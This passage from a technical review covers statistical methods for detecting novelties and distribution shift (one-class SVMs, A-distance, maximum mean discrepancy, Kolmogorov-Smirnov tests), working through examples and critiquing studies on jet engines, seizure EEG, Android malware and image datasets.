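An early study of jet engines shows how badly ν can predict the flag rate on new data. Before delivering an engine, the manufacturer slowly accelerates it from idle to full speed and then slows it back down, while gauges on the casing record its vibration. In *Support Vector Novelty Detection Applied to Jet Engine Vibration Spectra*, Hayton, Tarassenko and colleagues (2000) measured the strength of the vibration at a frequency tied to the rotation of a shaft. They averaged it within each of ten speed ranges, so ten numbers described each engine. They fitted a one-class SVM to 99 normal Rolls-Royce engines and tested it on another 40 normal engines and 23 with known abnormalities.

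With ν = 0.1, the model missed 2 of the 23 abnormal engines, but it flagged 11 of the 40 normal ones, or 27.5%. An engineer who took ν as the flag rate for normal engines would have expected 4 flags, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The probability of 11 or more would have been about 1 in 700, so the engineer would have wrongly concluded that production had changed. The flag rate for new normal engines may be even higher than 27.5%, because Hayton and colleagues used the same 40 engines to choose the kernel width.

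Each engine went through the test once, so this was novelty detection, not yet stream monitoring. The scores let the team rank the engines from most to least unusual for Rolls-Royce's engineers, which the team's earlier cluster-based method could not do. The team was also adapting its techniques to engines in flight.

### Seizures in brain recordings

*One-Class Novelty Detection for Seizure Analysis from Intracranial EEG* (Gardner, Krieger and colleagues, 2006) used the flag rate to raise alarms on recordings from electrodes on or in the brains of five people with epilepsy. The researchers divided the recordings into one-second windows that overlapped by half, computed three measures of the signal's energy in each window, and fitted a one-class SVM with ν = 0.1 to recordings made between seizures. Training the model requires no examples of seizures, which are rare and often require surgery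 to record.

The model accepts or flags a window every half second. Gardner and colleagues analysed a rule in which five or more flags among the last 20 outputs indicate a seizure. If the outputs are independent and the model flags 10% of normal windows, 20 normal windows will produce five or more flags about 4.3% of the time.

They checked both assumptions on 850 outputs from normal recordings. The flag rate was 10%, as intended, but the outputs were not independent. The probability of a flag was 0.3 after another flag and 0.078 after an accepted window. Neighbouring windows share half their data, which probably explains part of this dependence.

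These runs of flags leave the average rate at 10% but increase the standard deviation of the count by about a quarter. The chance of five or more flags in 20 normal outputs rises from 4.33% to 8.25%. The rule also misses more seizures. If a seizure raises the flag rate to 50%, the chance of fewer than five flags is 0.6% when the outputs are independent and 7.4% when the flags come in runs.

The team tested the detector on 41 normal recordings and 29 recordings with a seizure, each 15 minutes long. It detected 97.1% of the seizures and gave 1.56 false alarms an hour. After each alarm, it suppressed any others for three minutes. On average, the alarm came 7.6 seconds before the onset marked by experts, because some seizures set it off early. A simpler detector, which assumes that normal data follow a single Gaussian distribution, detected 95.8% of the seizures and gave 1.96 false alarms an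 hour.

Ten of the 16 false alarms on normal recordings came from one patient, so the average of 1.56 an hour describes none of the five patients well. It's also unclear which alarm rule produced that average. A rule that goes off by chance 8% of the time, applied twice a second, should give many more false alarms, even with three-minute pauses. The paper also gives the threshold as 0.8 and draws it at that height in plots of the flag rate, which would mean an alarm needs more than 16 flags in 20. The results probably come from this stricter rule.

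A detector from the company NeuroPace found 97% of the seizures in the same data with 0.013 false alarms an hour, about 120 times fewer. But its developers had tuned it to each patient using the test data, and it needed examples of seizures.

### Comparing two boundaries

Fitting a second boundary to the current data can reveal some changes that the first one misses. In *An Online Kernel Change Detection Algorithm*, Desobry, Davy and Doncarli (2004) fit a one-class SVM to the points just before a given moment and another to the points just after it, then measure how far apart the two accepted regions are.

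With a Gaussian kernel, each hyperplane cuts a cap off the sphere on which the mapped points lie. The vector w₁ points to the centre of the first cap and w₂ to the centre of the second. The angle θ from the centre of a cap to its edge satisfies cos θ = ρ/‖w‖. Desobry and colleagues compute

D = (angle between w₁ and w₂) / (θ₁ + θ₂).

The caps overlap if D is below 1 and are separate if it is above 1. The calculation needs only kernel values, because w₁·w₂ is the sum of αᵢβⱼk(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs of points, where αᵢ and βⱼ are the weights of the two fitted models.

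Suppose the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²) and the first window contains the points 0 and 1. Each has a weight of ½, ρ is 0.684 and θ₁ is 34.2 degrees. If the second window contains 0.5 and 1.5, the centres are 26.8 degrees apart and D is 26.8/68.4, or 0.39. If the second window instead contains 3 and 4, the centres are 89.6 degrees apart and D is 1.31.

Suppose the stream gets stuck at 0.5. This value scores 0.779, so the first boundary accepts every copy and the flag count is zero. The second boundary shrinks to a single point, so θ₂ is zero and D is 0.57. This is larger than the D for the shift by half a unit, and an alarm threshold of 0.5 on D would detect the stuck stream.

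D is zero when w₁ and w₂ point in the same direction, even if one window is much more spread out than the other, although Desobry and colleagues consider this case very unlikely in practice. They designed the method for abrupt changes and tried it on artificial signals and music. The method can miss a slow drift because its two windows are adjacent and move together. Kifer and colleagues kept their reference window fixed for this reason. The user also has to tune the alarm threshold.

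When ν = 1, each window's weight vector w is the average of that window's mapped points. The distance between the two averages is the maximum mean discrepancy, which researchers later developed into a separate test.

### Boundaries that follow the data

An operator may want the boundary to adapt to harmless changes, such as the slow ageing of a sensor, but refitting the model for every new point is slow. *An Online Support Vector Machine for Abnormal Events Detection* (Davy, Desobry and colleagues, 2006) introduced an algorithm that solves the optimisation problem sequentially as data arrive.

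A model that adapts to a stream must also forget old data. Krawczyk and Woźniak (2014), in *One-class classifiers with incremental learning and forgetting for data streams with concept drift*, modified a weighted one-class SVM for this purpose. In a weighted one-class SVM, each training point has an importance sᵢ that multiplies the penalty on its slack. This changes the cap on the point's weight in the solution from 1/(νl) to sᵢ/(νl). If a point's importance falls to 0.1 as it ages, its maximum weight is a tenth of the usual, so it has less influence on the boundary.

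Updating the model improves its novelty detection but makes it worse at detecting change. If brightness rises slowly and the boundary rises with it, the flag rate stays near 5%. An operator who wants to detect the drift should therefore also count the flags from a frozen copy of the original model.

Adding data can also change the flag rate when the stream is stable. In Tax and Duin's version of the method, the cap on each point's weight is a fixed constant C, so at most 1/C points can lie outside the boundary. With C = 0.02, that is 50 points, or 5% of 1,000 training images but only 0.5% of 10,000. *Constant False Alarm Rate for Online one Class Svm Learning* describes how false alarms become rarer and missed novelties more common as the training set grows. It proposes an online version that uses ν, so the cap shrinks as points arrive and the false alarm rate stays near its target.

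### The One-Class Drift Detector

Gözüaçık and Can (2020), in *Concept learning using one-class classifiers for implicit drift detection*, combined flag counting with refitting. With the default settings, their One-Class Drift Detector fits a one-class model to the first 250 points and raises an alarm if the model flags more than 30% of the next 250. After an alarm, it keeps only the latest 75 points, fits a new model to them, and waits for 175 more. If there is no alarm, the next point replaces the oldest one and the detector counts again.

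The detector was tested on 13 data sets, eight of them real, including data on electricity prices, flight delays and spam. Each time it raised an alarm, a Hoeffding tree, which is a decision tree that learns from one example at a time, started again from recent data. The measure of success was how accurately the tree predicted the answer for each point before learning the correct one.

The One-Class Drift Detector had the best average rank of 20 methods, 5.6, even though it did not use the true labels and 16 of the 17 rival detectors did. A tree with no detector had an average rank of 15.5. A difference in average rank had to exceed 8.22 to be statistically significant, so the new detector was significantly better than only three of its rivals.

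Gözüaçık and Can's choice of settings also favoured it, because they picked the window size and the 30% threshold that worked best on most of the same 13 data sets. On one artificial stream, changing the threshold from the default to 50% reduced the tree's accuracy from 97% to 26%.

The value of ν may also be a problem. The experiments used a one-class SVM with default parameters from the scikit-learn library, where the default ν is 0.5. If the experiments kept this default, the model would flag about half of all normal points, far more than the 30% that triggers an alarm. The detector would then raise an alarm nearly every time its window filled, and the tree would restart every 175 points whether or not anything had changed.

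Restarting a classifier at regular intervals can produce good accuracy. Gözüaçık and Can cite a study by Bifet in which a fake detector that gave an alarm every 60 points beat three well-known detectors on two data sets. They also cite work by Žliobaitė in which random alarms did as well as the best methods on the electricity data. Neighbouring points in such streams often have the same label, so a decision tree newly trained on recent points has an advantage even without any change. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the alarms marked real changes.

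Gözüaçık and Can acknowledge that their detector misses changes in the rule relating inputs to labels when the inputs themselves don't change. They add that when a harmless change in the inputs triggers an alarm, the tree loses useful information.

### Fifteen years of Android malware

Malware changes constantly because its developers add functions and try to avoid detection. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) asked whether the operator of a malware classifier can use one-class alarms to decide when to retrain it. They used 23,190 Android samples from five malware families, dated from 2005 to 2020. Each sample had 470 numerical features, such as the permissions a program requests and the system calls it makes.

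The team sorted each family's samples by date and divided them into batches of 50. The classifiers had to distinguish samples of one family, as it changed over time, from a fixed set of samples from another. The detector fits a one-class SVM to a batch and computes the ratio of flagged to accepted samples. It then computes this ratio for the next batch and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than a threshold. After an alarm, it fits a new one-class SVM and the classifier retrains.

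The table gives the average results for a neural network, the most accurate of the four classifiers when retrained on every batch. The two comparison detectors monitor changes in how well the samples cluster and in the maximum mean discrepancy.

| When the classifier retrains | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.825 | all |
| On every batch | 0.967 | none |
| After a one-class SVM alarm | 0.949 | about 65% |
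| After a clustering alarm | 0.948 | about 58% |
| After a maximum mean discrepancy alarm | 0.938 | about 69% |

When one-class alarms triggered retraining, the classifier kept 87% of the gain from constant retraining with about 35% as many retrainings. The one-class detector also needed the least computing time, because it refits only after an alarm.

These figures do not show that the alarms came at the right times, because the study did not compare them with retraining on a fixed schedule. Retraining on every third batch would have saved about two thirds of the retrainings without any detector. The missing comparison was the most important one, because random or regular alarms had already matched real detectors on other data.

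The accuracy figures are also too high. For each batch, the team tried up to 100 settings of the classifier and kept the one that did best on the 40 test samples. If 100 settings each had a true accuracy of 90% and their mistakes were independent, there would be a 77% chance that at least one got all 40 samples right. In practice, different settings make similar mistakes, so the effect is smaller.

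Berruz Chungata and colleagues acknowledge the tuning and call the results an upper bound. They argue that the comparison is still fair because they tuned every classifier the same way. But a classifier that retrains on every batch benefits from the tuning every time, while one that never retrains benefits only on the first batch, so the tuning exaggerates the value of retraining. The team also used test accuracy to choose the detector's settings from 540 combinations of ν and the alarm threshold.

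The detector itself is flawed because it compares the ratio of flagged to unflagged samples in its training data with the same ratio in new data. Suppose ν is 0.1 and the model flags 5 of the 50 samples it was fitted to, a ratio of 5/45, or 0.11. If it flags new samples from the same distribution as often as the jet engine model did, the next batch will have about 14 flags, a ratio of 14/36, or 0.39. The difference of 0.28 exceeds nearly half of the thresholds the team tried. Each refit therefore makes another alarm more likely, even if the malware hasn't changed. Held-out samples would avoid this, but a batch of 50 leaves few to spare.

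The ratio is also unstable when the flag rate is high. Going from 40 flags to 41 in a batch of 50 raises it from 4 to 4.56, so one extra flag could be enough to exceed all but the highest few thresholds.

The experiment also assumes information that an operator would rarely have. The detector receives the samples already sorted by family, which the classifier is supposed to determine. Retraining on a batch requires correct labels for its first 30 samples before the classifier handles the other 20.

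Gardner and colleagues monitored the flag rate of a one-class SVM in 2006, and the One-Class Drift Detector used a one-class SVM to detect drift in 2020. Both came before the work of Berruz Chungata and colleagues, who believe they were the first to detect drift with a one-class SVM.

### Long streams and the cost of kernels

Fitting a one-class SVM to 50 or 250 points takes little time but gives a rough boundary. A larger sample gives a better boundary but requires much more computation and memory. By the ν-property, a model fitted to a million images with ν = 0.05 has at least 50,000 support vectors, and checking each new image means comparing it with all of them. Storing the similarities between all pairs of training images would take about 8 terabytes, at 8 bytes per value.

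Learning from one point at a time doesn't solve this by itself. Suk and Kpotufe (2025), in *An Efficient Variant of One-Class SVM with Lifelong Online Learning Guarantees*, point out that the SVM's solution is a weighted sum over all the training points, so each update depends on similarities with points that have not arrived yet. They avoid the problem by using random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007.

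The technique replaces the infinite feature space of the Gaussian kernel with a finite list of sines and cosines. The computer draws d random frequencies ω₁ to ω_d and transforms each input x into the values sin(ωⱼx) and cos(ωⱼx), divided by √d. The dot product of two transformed inputs is then

(1/d) Σⱼ cos(ωⱼ(x − y)),

which approaches the kernel value as d grows. For the kernel exp(−(x − y)²), the frequencies come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. The true similarity of 0 and 1 is 0.368, and with 1,000 frequencies the typical error is about 0.02. The model now needs to store only one vector w of fixed length and one threshold ρ, however long the stream is.

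Suk and Kpotufe also change what the model minimises. Their method, SONAR, looks for the w and ρ that minimise

½‖w‖² + ½ρ² − λρ + E[max(0, ρ − w·x)],

where x is a transformed input, E is the average over the distribution of the data, and λ plays the part of ν. The new term is ½ρ². It makes the function curve upwards in every direction, so a simple algorithm that takes one small step per point reliably approaches the minimum.

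The new term also limits the rate of false alarms. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to ρ is zero, so ρ − λ plus the probability of a flag equals zero. The flag rate on normal data is therefore λ − ρ, which is less than λ whenever ρ is positive.

The steps of the algorithm lead to the same balance. If λ is 0.05, ρ is 0.03 and the step size is 0.01, each flagged point lowers ρ by 0.0098 and each accepted point raises it by 0.0002. The two effects cancel when the model flags 2% of points, which equals λ − ρ. An operator who counts flags from this model should therefore measure the normal flag rate on held-out data instead of assuming that it equals λ.

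Suk and Kpotufe prove that the fitted hyperplane lies at least as far from the origin as the best hyperplane that accepts all the data. A greater distance generally means a smaller accepted region, so the model should miss fewer novelties close to the boundary. For a finite stream of T points, they guarantee a false alarm rate below λ if the operator loosens the threshold to (1 − ε)ρ and T/log T is at least C/(ελ)², where C is an unspecified constant. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the condition becomes T/log T ≥ 40,000C.

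The lifelong guarantees cover streams that change. After a mild shift, earlier training can help the model, because its error bounds take into account how good it was at the start. For larger changes, a version called SONARC runs several copies of the model, restarts them at intervals that differ by powers of two, and uses them to detect change points. Its error guarantees are close to those of a procedure that is given the time of each change in advance and restarts at those times.

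## 2006 to 2019: measuring change in data with many dimensions

Kifer and colleagues left open which sets to compare when each data point has many measurements. There are too many boxes, the many-dimensional counterpart of intervals, to search them all. A box combines one interval for each measurement. Intervals can pick out 80,201 different groups from two windows of 200 points each, so with ten measurements there are about 10⁴⁹ combinations. The number is far larger for an image, where each of thousands of pixels is a measurement.

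### Training a classifier to tell old data from new

Shai Ben-David, a co-author of the 2004 paper, returned to the problem in 2006 with different colleagues, including Blitzer, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. A yes-or-no classifier defines the set of inputs that get a yes, so a type of classifier, such as all linear ones, defines a family of sets. The 2006 paper showed that finding the A-distance for this family is the same task as training a classifier to tell old data from new.

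Take equal numbers of old and new points, and let A be the region that the classifier calls new. Its error is the average of the share of old points inside A and the share of new points outside it:

error = ½(P(A) + 1 − Q(A)).

Therefore Q(A) − P(A) = 1 − 2 × error. The classifier with the smallest error gives the largest difference, and doubling that difference gives the A-distance:

d = 2(1 − 2 × error).

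An error of 0.5, no better than guessing, gives a distance of 0. An error of 0.4 gives 0.4, and an error of 0.1 gives 1.6, close to the maximum of 2.

No efficient method is known for finding the best linear classifier, so in practice the operator trains one in the usual way and accepts that it may miss part of the difference. Overfitting can also make the estimated distance too large. With 1,600 features, a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,601 points, however they are labelled. Given 800 old and 800 new points, it would make no mistakes on them, and the estimated distance would be 2 even if nothing had changed. The operator therefore has to measure the error on held-out points. With 100 old and 100 new held-out points, the estimated distance varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.14, so a value of 0.2 is weak evidence of change.

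Ben-David and colleagues tried the distance on a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. They trained it on 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, applied it to biomedical abstracts, and used 500,000 unlabelled words from each source to estimate the distance. They compared three ways of describing a word to the program:

| Description of each word | Distance | Training loss | Error on biomedical text |
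|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million original features | 1.796 | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of them | 0.223 | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations learned from both sources | 0.211 | 0.070 | 21.6% |

A classifier using the original features could tell the two sources apart with an error of only about 5%. The random combinations hid most of that difference, but they also hid what distinguishes a noun from a verb. A small distance between sources is therefore useful only if the description keeps the information the program needs for its task.

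### What the distance implies about a model's errors

An operator would like to turn the distance into a statement about mistakes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that does so. Take a classifier from a family with VC dimension d, and m unlabelled points from each distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

new error ≤ old error + ½D + 4√((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m) + λ.

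The old error is the classifier's error rate under the old distribution. D is the A-distance between the two samples, measured on the sets of inputs where two classifiers in the family disagree. The square root allows for sampling error. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on the two distributions that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

The regions where two classifiers disagree differ from the regions that each classifier labels yes. If one classifier recalls every woman whose image is brighter than 45 and another uses a threshold of 55, they disagree on the interval from 45 to 55. The 2006 version of the bound used the distance for the yes regions, but this doesn't work for some families of classifiers.

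Let h* be the best joint classifier. On new data, the deployed classifier can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The share of inputs on which they disagree differs between old and new data by at most ½D. On old data, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that share is at most the sum of their errors on old data. The new error is therefore at most the sum of the deployed classifier's old error, ½D and λ, plus the sampling term. With an old error of 5%, a D of 0.1 and a λ of 2%, this bound is 12% plus the sampling term.

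The sampling term is usually far too large for the bound to be useful. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on classifiers that judge whether an Amazon review is positive, using 1,600 word features and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. With these numbers, the sampling term is about 9, but an error rate can't exceed 1. They acknowledged that they had too little data for the bound itself, and instead checked whether errors increased with distance. On reviews of clothing, classifiers trained on more distant products did make more mistakes.

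The error can be high even when the distance is zero, because λ can be large. Suppose that calcifications are spread evenly between 0 and 10 mm, and that a screening programme lowers its threshold for recalling women from 5 mm to 3 mm. The images stay the same, so D is zero, but a model that followed the old rule perfectly is now wrong about the 20% of cases between 3 and 5 mm. Any threshold in that range makes errors that total 20% over the two rules, so λ is 0.2 and the bound, leaving out sampling error, is exactly 20%. If the programme reversed every decision, λ would be 1 and the bound would be 100%, which is true of any model.

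Estimating λ requires labels from the new distribution, and an operator with enough of those could train a new model on them. In the review experiments, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible, because most words people use to praise a book are also used to praise a shirt. If a hospital changed its diagnostic criteria, the same assumption would hide the change in how patients are labelled.

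The theory also covers retraining after a change. For a classifier like the one for reviews, and a combined difference of 0.715 between old and new data, the error bound is lowest when the old data are discarded once there are about 3,130 labelled new examples, because the error that old data introduce then outweighs the benefit of a larger training set.

### A classifier on a sliding window

Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues (2019) apply the same idea to a stream in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection with a Discriminative Classifier*. Their Discriminative Drift Detector, or D3, keeps the latest 110 points by default and treats the first 100 as old and the last 10 as new. It trains logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell the two groups apart.

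A classifier that labeled every point old would be right 91% of the time, so D3 measures separation by the AUC (area under the curve) instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a random new point gets a higher score than a random old one. It is 0.5 when the classifier can't separate the two groups and 1 when it separates them perfectly. If the AUC is 0.7 or more, D3 raises an alarm and discards the 100 old points. Otherwise it discards the oldest 10 and checks again when 10 more have arrived.

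With only ten new points, the AUC would reach 0.7 in about 2% of checks, or roughly once every 500 points, even if the scores came from a fixed formula and nothing had changed. The published pseudocode trains and scores the classifier on the same 110 points, which makes false alarms even more likely.

Gözüaçık and colleagues tested D3 and three other detectors on eight data sets, with a Hoeffding tree that restarted after each alarm. The tree was most accurate with D3 on five data sets and second most accurate with it on the remaining three. This is a good result for a detector that needs no labels, since the other detectors all use labels to monitor the tree's errors. But the difference between D3 and ADWIN, the best of the others, was not statistically significant. The team also chose D3's default settings from 175 combinations on the same eight data sets, while running the other detectors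 with their own defaults, and did not compare D3 with restarting the tree at regular intervals.

Because D3 uses logistic regression, it can detect only changes that a flat boundary can reveal. If brightness used to cluster around 50 and now alternates between 40 and 60, no single cut-off separates old readings from new ones, and the AUC stays near 0.5. Gözüaçık and colleagues planned a version with kernels for this reason.

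### The distance between two averages

Kernels also allow a comparison without any classifier. Map every point to its vector Φ(x) in the feature space, average the vectors in each window, and measure how far apart the two averages are. This distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the special case of Desobry and colleagues' method with ν = 1. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed it into a test. Its square needs only kernel values:

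MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent points from the old distribution, y and y′ are independent points from the new one, and E is the average. It adds the average similarity within the old data to that within the new data, then subtracts twice the average similarity between them.

With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, it is also zero for different distributions that have the same mean and variance. The MMD resembles the A-distance in form. It is the largest difference between a function's average over the old data and its average over the new data, for any function in a family of smooth functions. The A-distance instead uses functions that equal 1 inside a set and 0 outside it.

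MMD² can be estimated from two windows by adding the average kernel value over pairs of different points within each window, then subtracting twice the average over pairs with one point from each. For example, if the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²), the old window contains 0 and 1, and the new one contains 3 and 4, the average is 0.368 within each window and 0.005 between them, so the estimate is 0.726. If the new window contains 0.5 and 1.5 instead, the average between windows is 0.610 and the estimate is −0.485. The estimate can be negative even though MMD² can't, because it excludes each point's kernel value with itself to make it correct on average.

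A permutation test checks whether a value like 0.726 is larger than chance would usually produce. It pools the points from both windows, divides them again at random, and recomputes the estimate. If nothing has changed and the points are independent, the actual division is no more likely than any other to give the largest value. The points 0, 1, 3 and 4 can be split into two pairs in three ways, and the other two splits give −0.377 and −0.350. The actual value, 0.726, is the largest of the three, but this happens by chance a third of the time, so four points can't justify an alarm. With bigger windows, a computer tries perhaps 1,000 random divisions and raises an alarm if the actual value exceeds 95% of the results.

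The test worked well on some data with thousands of measurements per sample. Gretton and colleagues compared the activity of 12,600 genes in healthy and cancerous tissue, with only 25 samples in each group. When they set the threshold by resampling the pooled data, the test missed 1% of the differences and gave false alarms 4.5% of the time. They also derived a threshold that is valid for every distribution, but the test never detected the difference when they used it. For 25 samples that threshold is 0.98, and the test statistic can't exceed 1.41.

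Computation is a drawback for streams. Two windows of 1,600 points contain about 5 million pairs. Gretton and colleagues therefore offer a version that takes two old points and two new points at a time, computes

k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁),

and averages the results. It uses each point once and then forgets it. The estimate is noisier, but on three of four data sets this version reached a given rate of missed changes with less computation, by looking at much more data.

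### Why more measurements make a change harder to detect

Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that the number of dimensions matters, though the gene result might suggest otherwise. They also showed that earlier experiments had often made the task easier as they added dimensions.

Suppose every measurement follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and a change moves the mean of just one of them by 1. Adding measurements that don't change has no effect on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If every mean moves by 1 instead, each extra measurement increases the divergence. Gretton and colleagues had moved every mean in an experiment where the test lost power only slowly.

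When only one measurement's mean changes, MMD² shrinks towards zero as the number of measurements per point grows. With a Gaussian kernel whose width is the median distance between points, a common choice, MMD² is about 0.033 for 10 measurements, 0.0036 for 100 and 0.00037 for 1,000. The chance variation in the estimate shrinks more slowly, only about threefold for each tenfold increase in measurements. With 100 points in each window and a 5% false alarm rate, the test detects the change almost always with 10 measurements, about 90% of the time with 100, 30% with 1,000 and 10% with 10,000.

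Too small a width is far worse. If c stays at 2, MMD² falls from 0.0013 with 10 measurements to about 4 × 10⁻²⁵ with 100, because no two points are close enough to count as similar. The median distance isn't always the best width. Reddi and colleagues found that much larger widths worked better for Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, when used with a matching kernel.

Detecting a change means distinguishing MMD² from zero, which gets harder when its true value is almost zero. Part of the confusion about this came from a correct theorem that bounds the error in estimating MMD², whatever the number of dimensions. People mistakenly took the bound to mean that the test would keep its power as the number of dimensions grew.

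### A separate test for each measurement

A simpler method runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each measurement. With 32 independent measurements and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each test uses a level of 0.16%. This keeps the chance of at least one false alarm to at most 5%, even if the measurements depend on one another.

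With this correction and 1,000 points in each window, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic has to exceed 0.061 for a single measurement, 0.085 for 32 and 0.108 for 3,072, the number of values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Detecting a given change in one measurement therefore takes only about three times as many points when 3,072 are tested as when it is tested alone. The method is much weaker when a change is spread thinly over many measurements, and it can't detect a change that affects only the relationships between them.

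Monitoring many measurements at once requires fast updates. In *Fast Unsupervised Online Drift Detection Using Incremental Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (2016), dos Reis, Flach and colleagues keep a fixed reference window and a sliding current window for each measurement, as Kifer and colleagues did. They store the sorted points in a tree, with the difference between the windows at each point. A new point changes that difference by the same amount everywhere to its right. The algorithm records this amount once at the top of each affected branch and passes it down only when needed. The work per point grows with the logarithm of the window size, as it did with the 2004 tree. Processing 10,000 points with windows of 1,000 took 0.04 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds for repeating the ordinary test.

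dos Reis and colleagues then used the alarms to decide when to retrain a classifier on six data sets, including insect recordings and bicycle rentals. Unlike the tests of D3 and of the one-class detectors, theirs included retraining at random moments, the same number of times as with alarms. These are the averages for a nearest-neighbour classifier:

| When the classifier retrains | Accuracy | Labels needed |
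|---|---|---|
| Never | 49.2% | 2.8% |
| At random moments | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| After an alarm | 69.8% | 47.6% |
| After every point | 70.1% | 100% |

Retraining at the alarms did better than retraining at random moments on every data set, which is some evidence that the alarms' timing helped. But random moments sometimes fall close together, so the random schedule retrained on overlapping data and used fewer labels. Retraining at regular intervals would have been a stricter comparison. On the bicycle data, the alarms were so frequent that the classifier needed 98% of the labels. One reason may be that the detector tested every feature after every point at a fixed significance level of 0.1%, and the paper describes no correction for the number of tests.

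With another classifier, naive Bayes, the team also ran the test on the classifier's probability estimates instead of the features. The share of labels needed fell from 48% to 26%, while average accuracy fell only from 61.0% to 59.9%.

### Comparing the tests on altered images

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many of these methods on two sets of small images, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. They first reduced each image to a short list of numbers, then tested whether those numbers had changed. One reduction used the probabilities that an existing classifier gave to the ten classes. Others used standard linear methods or neural networks that compress images, and some of these networks were untrained.

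The team altered the test set by adding noise to images, rotating, shifting and enlarging them, removing examples of one class, and making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They applied most alterations at several strengths and to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. The table shows the share of all these alterations that some of the methods detected at the 5% significance level, for different numbers of new images. The team did not run the MMD test on 10,000 images because it required too much computation.

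| What the test compares | Test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Output of an untrained network | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Predicted class only | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Guesses of an old-or-new classifier | Binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

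Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the class probabilities did best overall, which is convenient because an operator already has the classifier. Reducing the dimensionality of the images first also helped the MMD test, as expected, since that test loses power in high dimensions. The old-or-new classifier did badly with few images because it needed half of them for training.

Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the shift. With 1,000 images, the best method detected 97% of the strongest rotations and enlargements but only 40% of the cases where examples of one class were missing. With 100 images, it detected 64% of shifts that affected every image and 25% of shifts that affected a tenth of the images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a method for finding single outliers might work better when a shift affects so few images.

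The tests also detected a difference between the original training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers generally treat as samples from one distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. This difference did not harm the classifier. To separate harmless shifts from harmful ones, Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the images that the old-or-new classifier is surest are new, and checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of the sample was enough to estimate the model's accuracy on the new data well, although the most unusual images may exaggerate the loss of accuracy.

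Comparing the model's outputs was less successful in the mammography tests of Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, where it missed most of the scanner shifts. One possible reason is that the few outputs of a screening model preserve less information about an image than ten class probabilities.

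## 2018 to 2026: one-class boundaries on the features of neural networks

AI safety researchers took up the problem of unfamiliar inputs in the 2010s. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, asked how a system's learned concepts will carry over to "radically new contexts". Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, warned that a model can be confident but wrong on unfamiliar inputs, and named change detection and anomaly detection among the fields that might help. By 2021, safety researchers were listing anomaly detection as a separate research problem.

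Many systems that need novelty detection take in images, sound or text. A one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel works badly on this raw data because distances between points become nearly equal when each point has thousands of measurements.

### Why distances become nearly equal

If each point has d independent measurements, each normally distributed with variance 1, the squared distance between two random points averages 2d, with a standard deviation of 2√(2d). As d increases, the average grows faster than the standard deviation, so the distances become more alike relative to their average. The last column of the table shows the effect on the Gaussian kernel when its width c is 2d, which gives a typical pair a similarity of about 0.37.

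| Measurements per point | Average squared distance | Standard deviation | Range of 95% of similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.025 to 0.975 |
| 100 | 200 | 28 | 0.27 to 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 283 | 0.36 to 0.38 |

With 10,000 measurements per point, every point is about equally similar to every other. A much narrower kernel doesn't help, because at c = 2 the typical similarity is e^(−10,000).

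A real novelty can get lost in this way. Suppose a strange point is off by three standard deviations in ten of its measurements. If there are only those ten, the squared distance from the centre is about 10 for normal points, with a standard deviation of 4.5, and about 100 for the strange point. If there are 10,000 measurements, the squared distance is about 10,000 for normal points, with a standard deviation of 141, and about 10,090 for the strange point, so roughly a quarter of normal points lie further out.

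The effect is weaker in real images because their pixels are not independent, but it does occur in practice. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to turn each of 10,000 harmless texts into 1,024 numbers. The distances of the texts from their mean closely followed the theoretical curve. Nearly all of the texts lay in a thin shell around the mean, with hardly any near the middle.

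They then tried to separate 2,000 toxic texts from the harmless ones. Plain distance from the mean gave an AUC of 0.733. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction relative to how much the data normally vary in it, gave 0.944, so the toxic texts were distinguishable in 1,024 dimensions with a suitable distance measure.

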